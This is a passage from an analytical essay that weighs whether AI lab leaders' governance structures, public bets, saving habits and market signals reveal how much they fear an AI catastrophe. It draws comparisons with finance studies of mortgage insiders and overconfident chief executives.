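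Founders who feared AI falling into the wrong hands would want all of this, but so would founders who just liked running their company. Lichtenberg cites finance professor Jay Ritter's figures showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* compared the plan with that of Palantir, whose three founders hold just under half the votes through a special share class also called F. Their wish for that control can be explained without any belief about extinction.

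Founders' extra votes would be better evidence of their beliefs if they cost the founders a lot of money, since investors might pay less for shares without influence. But Ritter found that technology companies with several share classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. Founder control may not have caused the higher returns, because strong companies may find it easier to impose, but the finding suggests that founders had little reason to expect to lose much money by keeping control.

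### What the founders gave to the trust

The founders' share controls the election of only three of Anthropic's seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four, which is enough to dismiss a chief executive. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the trustees choose new trustees by majority vote and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. The prospectus describes the trustees as financially disinterested, so a rising share price should not tempt them to excuse a dangerous decision.

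A founder who was indifferent to AI risk and could get 50.1% of the general vote would normally want that vote to elect the whole board. The trust is therefore the part of the structure that could reveal something about the founders' fears. How much it reveals depends on how much power they actually gave up.

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, under the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over day-to-day management and strategy, so they work mainly by choosing directors and giving advice. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* report, says the trust can also block important decisions, but that its governing terms are secret. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he had seen no explicit requirement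 that the board make decisions such as whether to release a dangerous model. It is odd that the founders left this vague, since they expected to face that decision.

The trust has not always used its power to choose a majority of the board. In early October 2026 it had filled only three of its four seats, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The two Amodeis and an investors' representative held three other seats, and the charter then in force gave Dario Amodei, as chief executive, the deciding vote in a tie.

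The founders also helped to select the first trustees, who included Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher. People whose main fear was an AI takeover might have been expected to appoint at least one specialist in preventing it. Christiano left in 2024 and joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in September 2026. The four trustees at the time of the listing were the head of a global health charity, a national security expert, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thought the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

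### How the founders could overrule the trust

According to Mowshowitz, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. The Class E shares exist at least partly for this purpose. The founders hold none of these shares, so they need to persuade their staff, who could in principle protect the trust by refusing. But employees who joined because they admired the founders, and whose savings are largely in Anthropic stock, may not want to side with the trustees.

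It is hard to tell whether the listing weakened the trust. Loops found nothing in the previous charter that let other shareholders override the trust. Converting the trust's special share into an ordinary one required its own consent and large majorities of several share classes. But loops also presumed that the secret trust agreement gave shareholders some way to dissolve the trust, so the new rules may have replaced an older way to do the same thing.

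The trust would become more powerful if most of the founders left. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that once the founders' special share disappears, the board will split into three groups of directors who serve staggered three-year terms. This makes a hostile takeover slower. The founders have therefore arranged for outsiders to restrain their successors more tightly than they restrain the founders. People who trusted only their own judgement about a dangerous technology would do this, but so would founders who cared mostly about their legacy.

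People also create independent boards to protect causes unrelated to AI. Fortune (2026) compared OpenAI's old structure with that of Ben & Jerry's, an ice-cream maker with an independent board that its owner, Unilever, could not easily remove. The trust also helps to attract customers and recruits who want a responsible lab. Its likelihood ratio should therefore be closer to 2 than to the 5 that might be appropriate for a real surrender of control.

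### Zuckerberg's votes at Meta

Zuckerberg owns roughly 13% of Meta's shares but has about 60% of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. He had a majority when the company listed in 2012, years before large language models, and he has never claimed that he needed it to protect humanity from AI. In 2019 he told employees that without voting control he would have been fired several times, which is enough to explain why he keeps it.

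Mark Zuckerberg's control of Meta has fewer limits than the Anthropic founders' control of their company. He can decide the election of every director, while they can decide three of seven. He has also used his control to resist shareholders. Meta spent years pushing back against investors who tried to raise concerns about children's safety, then agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve those concerns, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a copy of a Reuters report.

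Even the rule that lets Anthropic's founders give away nearly everything and keep their votes has a precedent at Meta. After Zuckerberg and Chan promised to give away 99% of their shares, Facebook proposed in 2016 to issue new non-voting shares, which Zuckerberg could give away while keeping control of the company. Shareholders sued, and the company dropped the plan in 2017. Zuckerberg dismissed fears of AI but still wanted to give away his shares and keep control, so wanting both is not evidence of fear.

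OpenAI's present structure is also weak evidence of what its leaders believe. Its nonprofit's safety committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety standards. Stokel-Walker traces this power to an agreement with California's attorney general. OpenAI needed the attorney general's approval for its 2025 restructuring, so leaders who thought AI was harmless would have signed the agreement too.

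### The vote to remove Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors (Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo) voted to dismiss Altman. The board said only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Many people assumed that the directors had seen something frightening in the lab, and Fortune still describes the dismissal as reportedly due in part to safety concerns.

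The directors' later accounts mostly support the board's statement. In an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever described a 52-page memo he had written for the independent directors. It began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. Sutskever said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, so a sudden alarming discovery is an unlikely cause. A law firm hired by OpenAI's new board also concluded that a breakdown in trust, not concern about safety, had led to the vote. OpenAI, which had just taken Altman back, published only a summary of that review.

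Toner said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, and that the directors had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. A director who thinks the product could be catastrophic has more reason to mind being misled about it. But directors of a bank or a toy company also dismiss chief executives they can't trust. If 15% of worried directors and 10% of unworried ones would have voted to remove Altman, as these four did, the vote is only weak evidence that the four were worried about AI risk, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5.

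The vote endangered an employee share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, lost Sutskever his board seat and effectively ended his career at the company. But he probably expected much milder consequences for himself, since he testified that he had not thought the employees would feel strongly either way. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft. Within three days of the vote, Sutskever said he deeply regretted his part in it and signed the employees' letter demanding Altman's return.

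Sutskever could still have thought OpenAI was dangerous under Altman when he reversed himself, because Microsoft had offered to hire Altman and his staff, who would probably have continued the same work there with even less oversight. Toner's reaction, as Sutskever recalled it, is more revealing. He testified that when executives warned that the company might collapse, she replied that allowing its destruction would be consistent with its mission. The directors also discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic and putting Amodei in charge, an idea Sutskever disliked. Few directors would consider either outcome unless they thought something mattered more than the company's survival. For Toner, who had worked on AI policy for years, that was most likely preventing an AI catastrophe.

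The episode also suggests that Anthropic's founders may have given up less control in practice than on paper. OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they could not make the dismissal last because staff and investors wanted him back. Anthropic's trustees might have the same trouble with Amodei, whose six co-founders hold many of the company's senior posts. Anthropic announced the trust two months before the OpenAI vote, so the founders could not have relied on this example when they designed it, but the example makes keeping the trust less of a sacrifice.

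## Betting and saving: what leaders and their critics stake on the future

A founder can want control of a company for many reasons, but people who bet on an event usually do so because they expect to profit. The odds they accept also indicate how likely they think the event is. Someone who risks $100 to win $300 if it rains tomorrow presumably thinks the chance of rain is above 25%, the break-even point.

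An ordinary bet doesn't work for human extinction, because a pessimist who won would be dead and couldn't collect. He would still lose money if humanity survived, so he should refuse the bet at any odds, even if he is almost certain of extinction. An optimist should accept at any odds, because if he lost, there would be nobody left to pay.

### Betting on the end of the world

In January 2017, Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky bet on whether AI would end the world by 1 January 2030 (Caplan 2017). Caplan, an economist who thinks fears of AI doom are fanciful, paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately. Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has warned about AI for more than two decades, must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by then. Because Caplan paid first, Yudkowsky can spend the money even if he turns out to be right. Neither man runs an AI lab, so the bet is relevant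 here mainly as a method that could be used with people who do.

Yudkowsky expects to repay the $200 only if the world survives, which has a probability of 1 − p. Let r be the yearly interest rate, after inflation, at which he would trade money now for money later. He gains from the bet if

100 > 200 × (1 − p) / (1 + r)^13,

and rearranging gives

p > 1 − 0.5 × (1 + r)^13.

In 2026 Caplan made a similar deal with Greg Colbourn, who also fears that AI will end the world soon. According to Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, he paid Colbourn $250 and will get back $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives until the same date. That was less than four years away, so Colbourn's belief threshold is higher than Yudkowsky's at most interest rates:

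| Real interest rate (r) | Yudkowsky, 13 years | Colbourn, about 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 5% | 6% | 39% |
| 10% | Zero | 27% |

These thresholds assume that the pessimist spends the money straight away and could not have borrowed it elsewhere. If a bank had offered Yudkowsky $100 at 2% above inflation, he would have owed it about $129 in 2030, compared with the $200 he will owe Caplan. He would repay neither loan if everyone was dead, so the bank's would have been the better deal whatever he believed about AI. If he could otherwise have borrowed only at 10% above inflation, Caplan's money would have been the better deal, again whatever he believed. The risk of extinction does not affect the choice between two loans, just as it did not affect the Anthropic founders' choice between keeping money and pledging it to reduce inequality.

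In *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Caplan called the wager primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, because at that rate he could have doubled his $100 without Yudkowsky.

The bet also covers less than "catastrophe", because Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface in 2030. Someone who expected AI to kill 99% of people, or to take permanent control and leave them alive, should have refused Yudkowsky's side. Yudkowsky also gave a motive other than money. He asked Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky would strongly prefer the world not to be destroyed and was trying to exploit Caplan's perfect record of winning public bets.

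Yudkowsky's acceptance of $100 on these terms is therefore evidence that he was willing to put his view on the record, but the amount is too small to show much more. Colbourn's deal costs him about 19% a year above inflation, a high rate for a loan. He may have had no cheaper way to borrow, or he may have wanted to make a point.

Caplan adds that he has never met an "AI doomer" who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the last years, although he thinks people who took the view seriously obviously would. But someone could take the view seriously and still not borrow. Lenders want monthly payments or collateral, and few would lend an ordinary person a large sum to be repaid all at once in ten years. A person who puts the chance of doom at 20% also sees an 80% chance of surviving with the debt. And someone who is trying to prevent the catastrophe may want savings in case they succeed.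 Heavy borrowing by a lab leader wouldn't clearly show a belief in doom either, since rich founders often borrow against their shares to avoid selling them and paying tax.

### Bets by people at the labs

People close to the labs have mostly bet on what AI will be able to do. In a 2024 interview, Altman said he and some other technology chief executives had a betting pool on when the first one-person billion-dollar company would appear. Late that year Miles Brundage, who had just left a senior policy job at OpenAI, bet the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus that AI would be able to do at least eight of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2027. Brundage would give $20,000 to charity if he lost, and Marcus would give $2,000 if he lost. Those odds made sense for Brundage only if he thought he had at least about a 91% chance of winning, unless he valued the publicity or didn't mind giving to charity.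 When Musk predicted in 2024 that AI would soon be smarter than any human, Marcus offered him a $1 million bet, which Musk did not accept.

None of this shows how dangerous they think AI is, since someone who expects AI to write prize-winning novels may expect it either to kill everyone or to cure cancer.

Holden Karnofsky's bet with Caplan bears more directly on harm. Karnofsky co-founded the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, is married to Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic's staff in 2025. As Caplan explained in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in any year up to 2044, the world's economic output is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise, Caplan wins $1,000. Both amounts rise with inflation, and Caplan judges the outcome.

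Karnofsky should accept if he puts the chance of one of these outcomes above 1,000/6,000, or about 17%. If output quadruples, though, he will probably be richer and care less about $5,000. If he would then value the money half as much, the threshold rises to about 29%. Output would have to grow by about 7% a year to quadruple in 20 years, more than twice its usual rate, so the bet shows that he takes a drastic change seriously. But by design it covers both boom and disaster, so he could have accepted it while putting the chance of disaster at zero. If he or Caplan dies before the bet is settled, no money changes hands.

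No leader of a frontier lab appears to have bet publicly on an AI catastrophe. A leader could bet on a disaster with survivors, such as an AI-caused accident that killed 10,000 people by 2030, and still be able to collect. But he would look as if he hoped to profit from the deaths, and if his own company's model was responsible, the victims' lawyers would show the bet to a jury. Many American states also refuse to enforce private wagers, and a sum that Caplan would risk would be too small to matter to a billionaire.

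A worried leader therefore has little reason to bet. If 2% of worried leaders and 0.1% of unworried leaders would bet, learning that a leader has not bet lowers the probability that he is worried only slightly, from a prior of 20% to 19.7%.

### Betting against the stock market

A person who expects a disaster can also bet anonymously, and for much larger sums, in the stock market. The economist Tyler Cowen has repeatedly challenged people who worry about AI to do so. In *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-writes, he suggested spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options. A put gives its owner the right to sell shares at a fixed price, so it becomes valuable when the market falls far below that price. Cowen argues that many of the bad scenarios, perhaps nearly all, include a period of great alarm when the owner could cash in before everyone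 died. He thinks few if any of the worriers buy puts, and suspects that deep down they don't expect things to get that bad.

Cowen was answering the journalist Tom Chivers, who expects AI to boost the economy enormously but sees a small chance that it kills everyone. Betting against the market would lose money in the first case and be pointless in the second. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, made a similar point from experience. People worried about AI safety had given him mostly optimistic investment advice, such as buying shares in Nvidia, and some recommended options that pay off if the market rises quickly. As investors, they agree with AI's greatest enthusiasts that the technology will be extremely powerful, while people who think AI is a bubble disagree with both groups.

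Whether someone worried about AI should buy put options depends on how a catastrophe would begin. Suppose an investor can pay $10,000 for puts that last a year and pay out $200,000 in a crash. Ignoring AI, she estimates a 5% chance of a crash that year, so on average the puts would break even. She also thinks there is a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe over the next ten years, and that a quarter of such catastrophes would start with a crash that left her time to spend the winnings. That adds about half a percentage point a year to the chance of a crash and makes the puts worth about $1,000 more to her. If she thought every catastrophe would start that way, the increase would be about $4,000 instead.

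Cowen's challenge therefore has some force against people who expect plenty of warning, but little against those who expect a sudden takeover, or a market that keeps rising while humans lose control of the companies in it. Puts on the whole market have also tended to cost considerably more than they pay out, because sellers want compensation for the risk of a crash. An extra $1,000 of value may not cover the difference. An investor who doesn't know when a crash will come has to keep buying new puts every year.

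Leaders have fewer ways to bet against AI than other investors do. American law forbids directors and officers of a listed company from shorting its shares, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. A leader who bet against other AI companies after seeing an alarming test result could face insider trading charges. Leaders could legally sell some of their own shares, and each of Anthropic's founders sold about 1.4% of their holdings at the listing. Keeping the rest doesn't show that they feel safe, because the shares and the cash from selling them would be equally worthless if AI killed everyone. A founder who expects either a boom or extinction should therefore keep the shares. Selling nearly everything would be better evidence that a founder thought AI was a bubble than that he feared AI.

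### What interest rates can show

Investors as a group might reveal a fear of extinction even if few of them buy puts. In January 2023 the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that this fear would show up in real interest rates (rates after inflation). Real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low, so they concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or investors were badly underestimating it.

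*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), the academic version of the argument, starts from the idea that people save so that they can spend later. They have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer in the future, or dead. When people save less and want to borrow more, lenders can charge more. The simplest version is an equation called the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g/σ.

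Here r is the real interest rate, g is the growth rate of consumption, and ρ is impatience, which includes the chance of not being alive to spend the money. The parameter σ measures how willing people are to move spending from one year to another. If σ is 1, ρ is 1% and consumption grows by 1% a year, the real interest rate is 2%. If people expected AI to raise consumption growth to 30% a year, the rate would be 31%.

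To test the link between real interest rates and growth, Chow and colleagues used bonds whose payments rise with inflation, along with professional forecasts for 89 countries. A country whose expected growth was one percentage point higher had a real rate about 0.6 points higher on these bonds. The link was about a third as strong when they estimated real rates from ordinary bonds. Expected growth explained at most about a quarter of the differences in real rates.

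The evidence on how fear of death affects behavior comes mostly from individuals. When a new AIDS treatment in Malawi lengthened people's lives, they saved more and spent more on education. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which usually kills in middle age, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Nobody has observed how a whole economy behaves when people expect extinction.

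Real rates have risen since then. The American ten-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022 and 2.91% on 2 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). Chinn's *Is It Real?* (2026) found that most of the increase in ten-year interest rates since February 2026 came from higher real rates, not higher expected inflation. Chow and colleagues predicted a rise in real rates, but there are more ordinary explanations. In a March interview, Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin mentioned central banks' efforts to control inflation and technology companies' enormous borrowing for data centres. The 30-year real rate was then 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years, but he considered it well within historical norms and far below what investors would demand if they shared the expectations about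 AI common in San Francisco.

Interest rates are a much better test for explosive growth than for the levels of extinction risk that AI leaders talk about. If every investor believed Amodei's 25%, took it to mean extinction, and spread it evenly over 20 years, the risk would be about 1.4% a year. By the Ramsey rule, real rates would then be about 1.4 percentage points higher than otherwise. If the risk were spread over ten years, it would be 2.8% a year. Real rates have actually risen 1.3 points since 2022. That doesn't mean investors agree with Amodei, but a fear as large as his could be hard to detect among the other things that move interest rates.

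Other economists doubt that even the direction of AI's effect on interest rates is clear. Caleb Maresca built a model in which AI raises growth from 2% to 11% a year while the interest rate on safe loans falls almost to zero, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In this kind of model, AI enriches people who own shares, while people who buy safe bonds may end up poorer and so want to save more. Nicholas Decker, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), suggests that AI may make goods better as well as cheaper. A dollar would then buy more enjoyment in the future than it does today, which is a reason to save. These objections apply to the effects of growth, but extinction would still make saving pointless.

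A few well-informed people at the labs could also be terrified of extinction without moving the bond market. An investor who correctly expects extinction can't get rich from that knowledge, because any bet on it would pay off too late. The most he can do is spend more of his own money now, which won't noticeably change the interest rate.

The best direct evidence shows long-term interest rates falling around major AI releases, whereas fear of extinction would predict a rise. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Rates fell by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds and stayed lower for weeks. The falls came mainly around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected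 general AI sooner.

In the simplest model, each release lowered the expected yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points, or lowered expected growth by half that much. An extreme outcome means either human extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters. Over 30 releases, the expected yearly chance would have fallen by almost 3 points in total, which would mean that investors had started out very frightened or very hopeful. Andrews and Farboodi find these numbers surprisingly large and discuss other explanations, including Maresca's. They conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, but can't tell what kind of transformation investors expect.

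### Saving for retirement

Saving is an implicit bet that the saver will be alive and will need the money, and some people who work on AI risk aren't making it. *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, an August 2025 article in *The Atlantic*, reported that Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts nothing into a retirement account because he doesn't expect the world to be around. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and has advised xAI, gave a similar reason. He expects everything to be automated by the time he could use the money, if people are still here.

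Unlike a small bet, a decision to stop saving can require a strong belief that the money will be useless. Suppose a 35-year-old could save $10,000, earn 5% a year above inflation, and have about $43,000 at 65. If he values a dollar at 65 as much as a dollar today, saving is worthwhile unless he thinks there is at least a 77% chance that he won't be able to use the money or won't need it. If his employer matches his contribution, as many American employers do, the figure rises to 88%. Someone who believed Amodei's 25% and had no other reason to stop should keep saving.

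But the 77% can include abundance as well as extinction. A person who puts extinction at 10% and abundance at 70% has as much reason to stop saving as one who puts extinction at 80% and abundance at zero. Musk has said that saving for retirement won't matter because AI will create a world of abundance (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*). Schrager (2026) writes in *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement* that Musk expects this within a decade or two, and replies that even AI can't suspend the basic laws of economics. The idea predates the recent alarm. Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023) found people who considered retirement accounts pointless because AI would rapidly transform society.

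Expecting powerful AI can also be a reason to save much more. If machines do all the work, people without savings may have no income, and those who own a share of the machines will be rich. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), an earlier paper by Maresca, models households that save at extremely high rates to compete for control of future AI labour. Two people with the same forecast of AI progress could therefore make opposite choices about saving, depending on whether they expect governments to share the gains.

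Many people who have no view on AI also fail to save. Roughly a quarter of American adults who haven't retired have no retirement savings. Soares's explanation makes his choice more informative than theirs, but it also means the evidence depends partly on what he says. Retirement saving is a poor test of the leaders' beliefs, because a founder with billions of dollars in shares will never need a retirement account and can spend as much as he likes today without using up his fortune.

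Decisions about having children could in principle distinguish fear from optimism better than savings can, because someone who expected abundance would have no reason to avoid having children. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, linked both subjects to AI when he announced his departure in January 2025. Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying that when he thought about where to raise a future family, or how much to save for retirement, he couldn't help wondering whether humanity would make it to that point. But Adler was not one of OpenAI's leaders, and he described a worry rather than a decision to save less or have no children.

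## What studies of other executives' personal choices have achieved

Likelihood ratios for AI leaders' actions are mostly guesses. Finance researchers who study bankers and chief executives rely less on guesswork. They collect records of the same personal decision by hundreds of people and check whether those with a particular belief or special knowledge decided differently from the others.

### Whether Wall Street saw the housing crash coming

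House prices in 20 large American metropolitan areas doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30% by the end of 2011. Banks had fed the boom through securitisation, bundling mortgages and selling claims on them to investors. After the crash, many people suspected that the bankers had known prices would collapse and had kept selling anyway. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, tested this by examining how people who worked in securitisation had bought and sold their own homes.

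A banker might keep selling mortgage securities despite private doubts because his bonus depends on it. Buying a second house does not affect his bonus, and he has good reason to think carefully about the price because a home is a large part of most owners' wealth.

Cheng and colleagues drew 400 managers from the registration list for the industry's largest conference, held in Las Vegas in early 2006. Most were vice presidents or managing directors at banks, hedge funds and mortgage lenders. The researchers preferred these managers to chief executives because the managers priced the securities themselves, while the head of a bank might hear about a problem late. A commercial database of deeds, tax assessments and addresses showed which homes each manager had bought and sold. It also covered people who owned no home, so the researchers could count managers who had not bought or sold one.

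The researchers built two comparison groups of 400 people each. The first was stock analysts who covered large companies other than homebuilders. These analysts worked for firms similar to the managers' and also prospered in the boom, but had no special knowledge of mortgages. The second was lawyers who did not practise real estate law, whom the researchers matched to the managers by age and place of work.

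If the managers knew that a crash was coming, they should have sold homes more often than the other groups in 2004–2006, or at least bought fewer. They should also have made more money from housing over the whole decade, and bought cheaper homes relative to their incomes. For purchases, the researchers concentrated on second homes and moves to a more expensive home, because people tend to buy a first home when they reach a certain stage of life, whatever they expect prices to do. This table gives the number of transactions per 100 homeowners:

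| Transaction | Year | Mortgage managers | Analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sold a home without replacing it | 2004 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| | 2005 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| | 2006 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| Bought a second or more expensive home | 2004 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| | 2005 | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| | 2006 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 6.2 |

The managers bought more often than both other groups in all three years. After adjusting for age and for whether people already owned several homes, only the 2005 gap with the analysts is too large to be explained by chance. Informed managers should have bought less, and there is no sign in the figures that they did.

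Their results were no better. Between 2000 and 2010, all three groups would have done better keeping their original homes than trading, and trading cost the managers 2.7 percentage points more than it cost the analysts. If anyone had secretly known the crisis was coming, it should have been the people selling mortgage securities at the worst-hit firms. But managers at firms that sold the securities did 6 points worse than those at firms that bought them, and managers at the firms whose shares fell furthest in the crisis did worse than those at the firms that held up best.

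The managers paid 3.4 times their income on average for homes during the boom, up from 3.2 before it, and the analysts' figure rose by the same amount. This makes it less likely that large bonuses led managers to buy despite their fears, because someone who expected the boom to end would have treated a bonus as temporary and bought modestly. Cheng and colleagues also found little sign that managers borrowed a larger share of the price or bought in states where lenders can't pursue a borrower's other assets, as they would have if they had feared a crash and planned to leave the loss to their lenders. The managers sold slightly more often in 2007 and 2008, but the difference seems to have come mainly from people who had lost their jobs.

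The study had no data on the managers' other investments, so some may have bet against housing in the stock market. The managers were also not poor borrowers with risky loans, so they could have known that those loans were bad without expecting house prices to fall everywhere. Still, the results make it unlikely that most managers foresaw a general crash.

These managers apparently believed in what they were selling, whereas critics of AI leaders often assume that an insider who sells something dangerous knows more about the danger than he admits. The managers' pay may have helped create their belief, as a founder's stake can, but the study can't establish where it came from. Because the managers were also badly wrong, personal choices showing that AI leaders were calm about extinction would be good evidence of what they think but much weaker evidence that AI is safe.

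### Chief executives who kept their options too long

Malmendier and Tate (2005), in *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, used chief executives' personal holdings to identify those who overestimated their companies. Companies often pay chief executives partly in share options, which let them buy shares at a fixed price, typically for ten years. That price is usually the market price on the grant date, so an option becomes valuable if the shares rise.

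An ordinary investor should usually wait before exercising a stock option, since the shares may rise further. But a chief executive can't sell his options or bet against his company's shares, and his career depends on the same company. So once the shares have risen far enough, he should exercise the options, sell the shares and invest the money elsewhere.

Malmendier and Tate calculated how far a company's shares must rise before its chief executive should exercise some of his options, assuming he has a typical dislike of risk and about two-thirds of his wealth in the company. Five years after the grant, he should exercise at least some of them if the shares have risen by more than 67%. They labelled a chief executive overconfident if he passed up this opportunity at least twice. Their two other tests were whether he ever held an option until its final year and whether he habitually bought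 more of his company's shares.

Their data covered 477 large American companies from 1980 to 1994. They applied the 67% test only to the 113 chief executives who had at least two chances to fail it. Of these, 58 failed, and the other 55 were the comparison group. The restriction matters because a chief executive whose shares never rose can't hold valuable options too long, however overconfident he is.

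In Malmendier and Tate's model, an overconfident chief executive thinks his projects are better than they are, so he also thinks investors undervalue his company. This makes him reluctant to issue new shares to pay for projects, and he invests freely only when the company has cash. Malmendier and Tate therefore predicted that his company's investment would rise and fall with its cash flow more than at other companies, especially if the company would otherwise have to issue shares.

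Consistent with this, each extra dollar of cash flow was associated with about 23 cents more investment under the executives who failed the 67% test than under the others. When the researchers used the final-year test, the gap was about 50 cents among the 20% of companies that most needed to issue shares, and the researchers found no clear gap among the rest.

Malmendier and Tate (2008), in *Who makes acquisitions?*, found that overconfident chief executives had 65% higher odds of making an acquisition. In the 394 companies with enough data, those who had held an option to the end made at least one acquisition in 16% of years, compared with 11% for other chief executives. They also found that investors reacted worse to overconfident chief executives' deals. The buyer's shares lost 0.90% on average in the three days around the announcement, compared with 0.12% for other chief executives' deals.

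Chief executives probably didn't hold their options because they had good news that investors hadn't heard, since waiting should then have paid off. Those who waited past the 67% point beat the American stock market only 46% of the time, and the link with investment was just as strong among those who lost money by waiting. Tax could explain why they delayed using their options, but not the pattern of investment or takeovers. Laziness is also unlikely, because more than 68% of those who held an option to the end had made other transactions in their holdings in the previous two years.

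The 2008 paper added a check that did not depend on options. The researchers searched five business publications for articles describing each chief executive as confident or optimistic, or as cautious, reliable, frugal and so on, and read them to make sure the words referred to the right person. Chief executives whom the press called confident were more likely to hold their options too long.

### Whether late option holders are really overconfident

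If holding options too long reflects a lasting trait, people should keep doing it when they change jobs. In *Does CEO's Holding of Vested Options Measure Overconfidence?*, Bayat, Salehnejad and Kawalek followed 35 chief executives who had each led two firms. The 67% test classed 57% of them as overconfident at one firm but not at the other. Tossing a coin for each job would have produced about 50%. These executives tended to hold their options at firms with strong growth prospects and plenty of cash, and to exercise them at weaker firms.

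Thirty-five people is a small sample, and Bayat and colleagues had to estimate the value of many options from aggregate figures, while Malmendier and Tate had details of each grant. Some of the apparent changes may therefore be errors. The original results also held in some comparisons between different chief executives of the same company, so permanent features of the company can't explain them. But a company's fortunes vary from year to year, and Bayat and colleagues' results suggest that those fortunes affect the choice a good deal.

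Late holders may also be less able. *What is CEO overconfidence?* (Kaplan, Sørensen and Zakolyukina, 2022) compared the option test with personality ratings from four-hour interviews with 67 people who led public companies, typically after the interview. The nine who had held options to the end scored lower on listening and openness to criticism, as overconfident people might, but also on analytical skill and general ability. Some of them may simply have misjudged when to exercise their options. The link between late holding and investment remained after the researchers allowed for ability.

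Both criticisms also apply to AI leaders. A gift to AI safety may depend on how well the giver's shares did that year, and a leader who has taken no precautions may never have worked out which ones would help. The belief threshold is based on the assumption that people weigh what they stand to gain and lose, but even chief executives with millions of dollars at stake apparently don't always do so.

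### What a study of AI leaders would need

The housing and option studies worked because hundreds of people made the same kind of choice, on record, and the researchers could say in advance what each belief implied. Someone who expects house prices to crash, for example, should not buy a second home. It is much harder to find a choice that would show whether an AI leader expects extinction, since neither selling shares nor building a shelter would protect them from it. Cheng and colleagues preferred to study homes partly because, as they point out, loyalty affects what people do with their own company's shares.

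Some useful records are public, at least in the United States, but each has gaps:

| Public record | What it contains | What it misses | Would fear of an AI takeover change the choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share trades by directors and top officers of listed companies | Date, price and number of shares | OpenAI and other unlisted companies | Hardly |
| Private foundations' tax returns | Each grant and its recipient | Personal gifts and grants from donor-advised funds | Yes, through the choice of cause |
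| Federal political donations | Donor, employer, amount and recipient | Money that passes through nonprofits with secret donors | Yes, if AI safety laws are at issue |
| Property deeds and tax records | Purchases, sales and mortgages | The real owner, if a company or trust holds the property | Hardly |

Charitable records have a serious gap because Amodei's only known large gift of shares went to donor-advised funds, whose public returns list the grants but not which donor recommended them. American records also cover less of what leaders in London, such as Hassabis, do with their money.

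Before looking at any data, researchers could predict that leaders who fear an AI catastrophe will give a larger share of their charitable donations to AI safety, and a larger share of their political donations to supporters of AI safety laws, than similar people do. As a check, they could also predict that both groups will sell shares and buy remote property equally often. If those rates differed, the groups would probably differ in something besides fear of AI, such as how recently they became rich.

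The natural comparison group is founders and senior executives of equally valuable technology companies that don't train frontier models. Researchers could match them to AI leaders by age, wealth and the number of years since they became rich. Both groups would face similar taxes and receive similar requests for money. But many people in the comparison group also worry about AI. Tallinn would qualify, and he has given more to AI safety than most lab leaders are known to have. The comparison could therefore show whether AI leaders act more worried than their peers, but not how worried either group is.

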